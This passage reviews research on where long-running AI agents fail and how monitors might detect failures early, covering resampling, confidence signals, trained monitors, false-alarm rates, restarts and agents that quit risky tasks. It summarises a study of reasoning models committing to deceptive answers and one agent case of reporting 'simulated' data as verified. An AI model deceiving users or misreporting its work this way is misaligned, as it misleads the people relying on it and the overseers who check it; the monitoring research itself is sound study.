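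Barke and colleagues label the "first unrecoverable failure" in each of their 115 failed runs. Annotators work backward from the end of a run to the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. The label describes only that recorded run, so annotators would mark a failure as unrecoverable even if half of all fresh attempts from that step would have succeeded.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,184 failed runs in which agents worked through a command line. They say explicitly that they call an error unrecoverable only in the sense that they saw no recovery. In each run they marked the decisive error (at a median of step 7), the point after which no recovery followed (about step 12) and the first visible sign of failure (about step 16).

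An example from Zhao and colleagues shows that a run can still be recoverable after the step labeled as the point of loss. At step 2, an agent tried to enter a code repository, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong directory and did not notice the mistake until step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository. Zhao and colleagues put the loss at step 6, but even at step 23, an agent with enough steps left could have moved the finished pages into the repository.

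Mistakes are also common in runs that succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that research a question on the web.

People often disagree about which step contains the decisive error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Annotators looked for the earliest decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end of the run. In one run, an agent mistook a nightly room price for the cost of a two-night stay, and later budget checks didn't correct it. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases.

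Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement, but their annotators started from a draft written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar.

Automatic methods match the human labels less often as runs get longer. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the labelled step in 24.1% of runs. Barke and colleagues' method found it in up to 83% of runs that handled cloud-service incidents, but those runs had a median of only three steps. On web and file tasks, with a median of 33 steps, it found the labelled step in 32% of runs. A higher score would mean better agreement with annotators, but it would not show that the agent's chance of success changed at the labelled step.

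Part of the difficulty may be that many runs have no single decisive step. Shen and colleagues instructed their judges to identify one, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* excludes failures without a single decisive mistake from its first-mistake analyses. The task was lost gradually in 30 of the 47 coding runs, and if that proportion is typical, the question of which step was decisive will often have no good answer.

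### Do reads or changes decide a run?

The finding that decisive steps are usually reads seems to conflict with *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which attributes failures mainly to actions that change something. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Changes such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund made up only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps.

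The analysis compared the number of changes in each run with the number in a correct solution, did the same for other actions, and estimated how each difference affects the odds of success. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of changes cut the odds by 96%, enough to turn an 80% chance of success into about 14%. Each additional mismatch in the number of other actions cut the odds by 19%. For GPT-5, a mismatch in the other actions had no clear effect.

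The two results measure different things. τ-bench determines success largely by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an extra cancellation or a missing refund is almost a failure by definition. The count covers the whole run and doesn't show when the agent's chances of success fell. For example, an agent may misread a refund rule at step 4 and issue the wrong refund at step 12. Prefix values would probably drop near step 4 if the misreading makes the wrong refund likely, whereas Cuadron and colleagues would count the refund at step 12.

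The tasks also differ in how easily mistakes can be undone. A coding agent can rewrite a bad edit as long as it has steps left, so a wrong idea about the task is often harder to correct than the files. A customer-service agent may be unable to reverse a cancellation. The regression can't separate the effect of a wrong change from the difficulty of the task, because hard tasks may produce both more mismatches and more failures.

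Cuadron and colleagues also define a decisive deviation as the first action at which a failed run departs from a successful one. That action may not have caused the failure. The agent might take a harmless detour at step 3 and make its fatal mistake at step 15. Resuming the agent repeatedly from just after step 3 would show that the detour was harmless, because many of the attempts would succeed.

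Even if an agent forms the wrong idea while reading data, the best place to stop the error may be the change that follows. Cuadron and colleagues built SABER, a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks a simulated user for confirmation before each change. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, it raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3-Thinking from 58.5% to 78.2%. Reminders and confirmation each contributed about ten points. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere, and Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the corrected shop tasks fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

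### When does a model commit to a deceptive answer?

The same resampling works on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Merrill and Srivastava used it in *The Point of No Return* (May 2026) to find where models become committed to deceiving someone. Text is easier to restore than a container because a program only has to copy the sentences written so far.

The researchers placed four open reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous, without asking them to deceive. In one, a job candidate can claim to have a better offer than it really has. In another, a financial adviser earns the most by recommending the worst product. A program has access to the true facts, so it can label each answer automatically. The researchers kept situations in which a model had sometimes answered honestly and sometimes deceptively, so the outcome was open at the start.

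For each tested sentence, the model was given the reasoning up to that point and finished it 50 times. A sentence counts as a deceptive commitment if it raises the share of deceptive answers by more than 30 percentage points, for instance from 20 of 50 to 40 of 50. A 30-point rise is about three standard errors, so sampling error alone would rarely produce one.

Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of the reasoning traces that ended in deception contained such a jump. On average, the first jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The search found no jump in the remaining traces, perhaps because the share rose gradually, just as the chance of success fell gradually in some coding runs. Human readers could usually recognise a jump. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the sentence where the jump occurred, and in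 79% when it included that sentence.

The automatic labels are cruder in some situations than in others. For example, a model that guides someone through a maze counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that is not on a shortest path, so an honest mistake gets the same label as a lie.

A jump is not necessarily a point of no return, despite the paper's title. A rise from 10% to 45% would count as a jump, although most continuations would still be honest. The estimate also applies only to one model under specific sampling settings. Because the model has not yet acted on its reasoning, an operator who notices the commitment can delete the text and let the model start again.

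## Can the point be recognised while the agent is still working?

Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts to locate the loss in one run that they already knew had failed. A monitor on a live run has only the task and the steps so far. At best, it could compute the prefix value, which is the agent's chance of success from that step. If half of all continuations would succeed, no monitor can predict how this run will end, because that depends on choices the agent has not made yet.

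### Confidence in the middle of a search

A simple way to monitor an agent is to ask it how sure it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that research a question on the web, using up to 80 tool calls. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, tried each of 646 questions eight times. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which test the ability to find hard-to-find facts, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. At every step the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of the model's uncertainty about each token it wrote.

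When the agent gave its answer, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals did not help. An alarm at any confidence below 90 would have caught 96% of the failures at the halfway mark, but 64% of its alarms would have been right, which is close to the 62% failure rate across all runs.

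Li and colleagues attribute this to agents switching approaches. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It rated its first two searches at 70 and 65, then switched to an approach that combined the clues and led to the answer. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5, but nobody knows during a run which switch will be the last.

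The wording of the question may have contributed. In the main tests, the agent rated how likely its next action was to return useful information, rather than how likely it was to reach the right answer. Two versions that asked about the final answer gave the same pattern, but those tests covered only one model.

A search agent can drop a bad idea and lose only the steps it took, whereas an agent that runs commands leaves changed files behind. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, confidence was more informative, with halfway scores of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, and agents switched direction less often. Research runs also contain some early information. A second model that read BrowseComp transcripts for patterns such as repeated failed searches scored 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

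### Hard tasks and failing runs

Even these modest scores may overstate how well a monitor can predict whether a particular run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs in Django. An agent fixed one of them in nine out of ten attempts and the other in one out of ten. A monitor that ignores what happens during the runs and gives every attempt at the second bug a higher risk score has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same bug, its AUROC is 0.50, because they all get the same risk score.

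The researchers therefore compared only runs of the same task by the same model. On 67,074 coding runs by one strong model, their predictors scored between 0.49 and 0.50 at every point from turn two to turn twenty, although the usual score across all tasks was about 0.66. EarlyEval, a published monitor, scored 0.72 across tasks before the agent had done anything. On runs by weaker Llama models, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, so strong agents' failed runs seem to look much like their successful ones.

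Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that measuring progress as a percentage can leak information about the outcome. They rebuilt the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces*, which scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through a run but only 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, even though it saw about as much of the run. Long runs fail more often, and a cut at 25% reveals how long the run will be, which a monitor on a live run doesn't know.

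Replaying recorded runs with a fixed token budget showed how good a monitor would have to be. Stopping runs after five turns was worthwhile only when the monitor's score within tasks reached 0.84 to 0.93, and real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 that early. Choosing which tasks to attempt saved far more tokens than stopping runs early. This calculation counts only tokens, so a monitor that prevents a damaging leak could be worth having at a lower score.

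### Monitors that report earlier warnings

Several groups report better results with monitors trained to recognise failing runs. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 2,183 runs by agents that use websites in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*. A monitor trained to treat every step of a failed run as bad will also flag sensible early steps, so the researchers had a language model find the "key step" of each failed run, the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there on as failing. Their monitor counts signs of trouble such as repeated clicks and error messages, and it can also sample the agent's next action ten times to check whether the answers agree.

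In one run, the agent had to set a date in January 2030 but clicked "Previous Month" at step 8 instead of opening the list of years. The estimated risk crossed the alarm threshold at that step, and the agent continued until it reached the limit of 30 steps. At the same threshold, the monitor would have stopped 28% of successful runs when trained on key steps, compared with about 90% without that training. Part of that drop is automatic, because labelling fewer steps as failing lowers all the risk scores.

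*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on how each run ended, without step labels, to predict whether a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. Two simpler monitors caught most failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but usually just before the end. On the paper's lead score, which is higher when the first alert comes earlier, PrefixGuard averaged 0.15 to 0.39 and the simpler methods 0.03 to 0.12. Training on outcomes can miss errors that don't make a run fail. In 21 of 265 shop runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent had broken a rule about using its tools.

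The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a small language model called Fail-Fast that reads a bug report and the coding agent's last eight steps. During training, Wang, Lyu and colleagues also replayed each run and tested its unfinished fixes so that the model could learn from partial progress. Fail-Fast raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

| Monitor | False alarms allowed | Failing runs caught | Tested on new tasks? |
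|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, web agents | 5% / 20% | 20% / 41% | Yes, including new types of website |
| Huang and colleagues, PrefixGuard | 10% | 56% to 93%, depending on the benchmark | No separate result |
| Wang and colleagues, Fail-Fast | 5% / 25% | 31% / 68% | Yes, but from the same benchmark |

The rows are hard to compare because the tasks differ and Pan and colleagues count a detection only if it comes at or after the key step. Their monitor did almost as well on a type of website absent from its training as on familiar types. Fail-Fast, trained on one model's runs, caught 23% to 35% of failing runs by three other models at the 5% setting. For the weakest of the three, a rule that only counted steps caught as many but saved fewer tokens. A version of Fail-Fast without the agent's recent steps as input caught 23% of failing runs by the model whose runs it was trained on,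 compared with 31% for the full version. Much of what Fail-Fast detects is therefore probably that a task is hard or a run is long.

*AgentForesight* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that either continues or raises an alarm after every step. Its training data pair safe runs with failed ones in which several AI judges confirmed the decisive error.

### Evidence that is absent and evidence that nobody uses

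A monitor may miss a failure because the transcript contains no sign of it, or because the monitor overlooks the sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to see how often each happened. A language model read every run in full and recorded where the error began, what contradicted it and how the agents reacted.

In 68 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. The agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The researchers estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have detected the error in 74% of the runs, and human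 review in 33%. Nobody reran the agents with such a judge, so it is unknown how many failures it would have prevented.

The study also leaves out successful runs. Agents often make mistakes and correct them, so successful runs probably contain contradictions too. A judge that raised an alarm at every contradiction could stop many runs that would have succeeded. The annotating model also had the advantage of knowing that every run had failed.

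Sometimes a program can check the evidence directly. Dubey compared a monitor of agent behaviour with a program that recalculates the agent's reported total from the agent's tool results. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the program's share of failures caught to 96%.

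In the other 27 runs, nothing in the transcript contradicted the error, so a more careful reader would not have helped. Somebody would have had to get new information, for example by running a test or querying a database.

The agents don't cause every failure. In 25 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When, a content filter stopped the agents, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that none of them had written. Who&When names an agent other than the coordinator as responsible for 21 of these failures. *AgentForesight* uses the same collection as a test, so a monitor that correctly found no decisive error by those agents would be scored lower.

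### When is a warning early enough?

A warning is usable if the response can be completed before the point of no return. In Shen and colleagues' coding runs, the certified point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, or two steps in runs with one sudden loss. If each step takes 10 seconds and the monitor recognises the mistake immediately, a person who needs 30 seconds to respond would have 30 seconds to spare with a six-step gap but would be 10 seconds late with a two-step gap.

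Unlike a car, a software agent can usually stop instantly. If the alarm pauses the agent and no backup is about to expire, the alarm only has to come before the fatal call, and the reviewer can then take an hour. Advice has to arrive while the current run can still succeed. A fresh start can work later than that if the damage is confined to the workspace and enough budget is left.

False alarms limit how often an operator can practically pause a run. Suppose 2% of runs are failing, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the healthy ones. In 1,000 runs, it flags 18 of the 20 failing runs and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. This problem is less visible in benchmarks because so many of their runs fail. At the 5% setting, 76% of Fail-Fast's alarms were correct, but a third of the runs were failures. If only 2% of runs failed and the detection and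 false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per run. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would flag 39% of healthy runs over 50 steps, if the errors were independent. A second monitor can help. If it had the same 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate and examined the 116 alarms, about 16 real and 10 false ones would remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both read the same transcript.

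Alarms that are right 16% of the time may still be good enough. Five or six false alarms for each real one are acceptable if each takes a minute to review and the failure would destroy a company's database, but not if every alarm throws away hours of work.

### Restarting, advising and quitting

An agent can notice a problem without fixing it. In the 95 failed runs, agents responded to signs of trouble 34 times, and no response fully removed the error. Usually they changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same loop returned in another form.

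A restart removes the belief along with the transcript. When Fail-Fast raises an alarm, its companion RestartSmart restarts the same model and gives it the edits from the stopped run, which the agent can inspect, apply or ignore. At the 25% false-alarm setting, this raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 44% more tokens. A restart without the old edits reached only 66.8%. Keeping the edits mattered most after false alarms, when the agent failed in 9% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 28% after a restart without them.

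On research questions, Li and colleagues got more right answers by letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low than by making it reflect whenever its confidence dropped during the run. Both methods took a similar number of steps. Restarting at the end suits tasks where a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but it comes too late for an agent that can delete files during the run.

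The system in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's last five steps for invalid actions, loops and claims that don't match what the agent has seen. When it finds a problem, it leaves the run intact and gives the agent advice, including up to five lessons from similar problems. It stores a new lesson only if the agent appears to recover.

The researchers copied the agent's state at 200 of these moments and continued from each copy both with and without the advice. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without it, according to Sentry's own checker. The final score was better with advice in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101. The agent got past a third of the problems without advice, so at least those alarms did not mark points of no return.

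Sentry's benefit also depends on intervening selectively. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent's average reward was 0.170 without help and 0.468 with Sentry. When the researchers removed the check on whether the agent needed help, the reward fell to 0.136. They also tried AgentForesight as a live monitor with the same agent. Scores rose slightly on two of four benchmarks and fell slightly on the other two, while token use rose to 2.44 times the original. An auditor that can locate errors may therefore help little if the agent can't repair them.

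An agent can ask a person or give up without having to repair anything itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without making clear which person is meant, so the safe response is to stop and ask.

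Telling the agents that they were allowed to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or lacked information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Models responded very differently. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit 12%, and its score rose from 1.8 to 2.1, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

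The loss of helpfulness was small here but may be larger in ordinary work. ToolEmu's tasks are deliberately vague, its simulator is designed to make agents fail, and most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. An agent that stopped in 72% of routine tasks would be little use.
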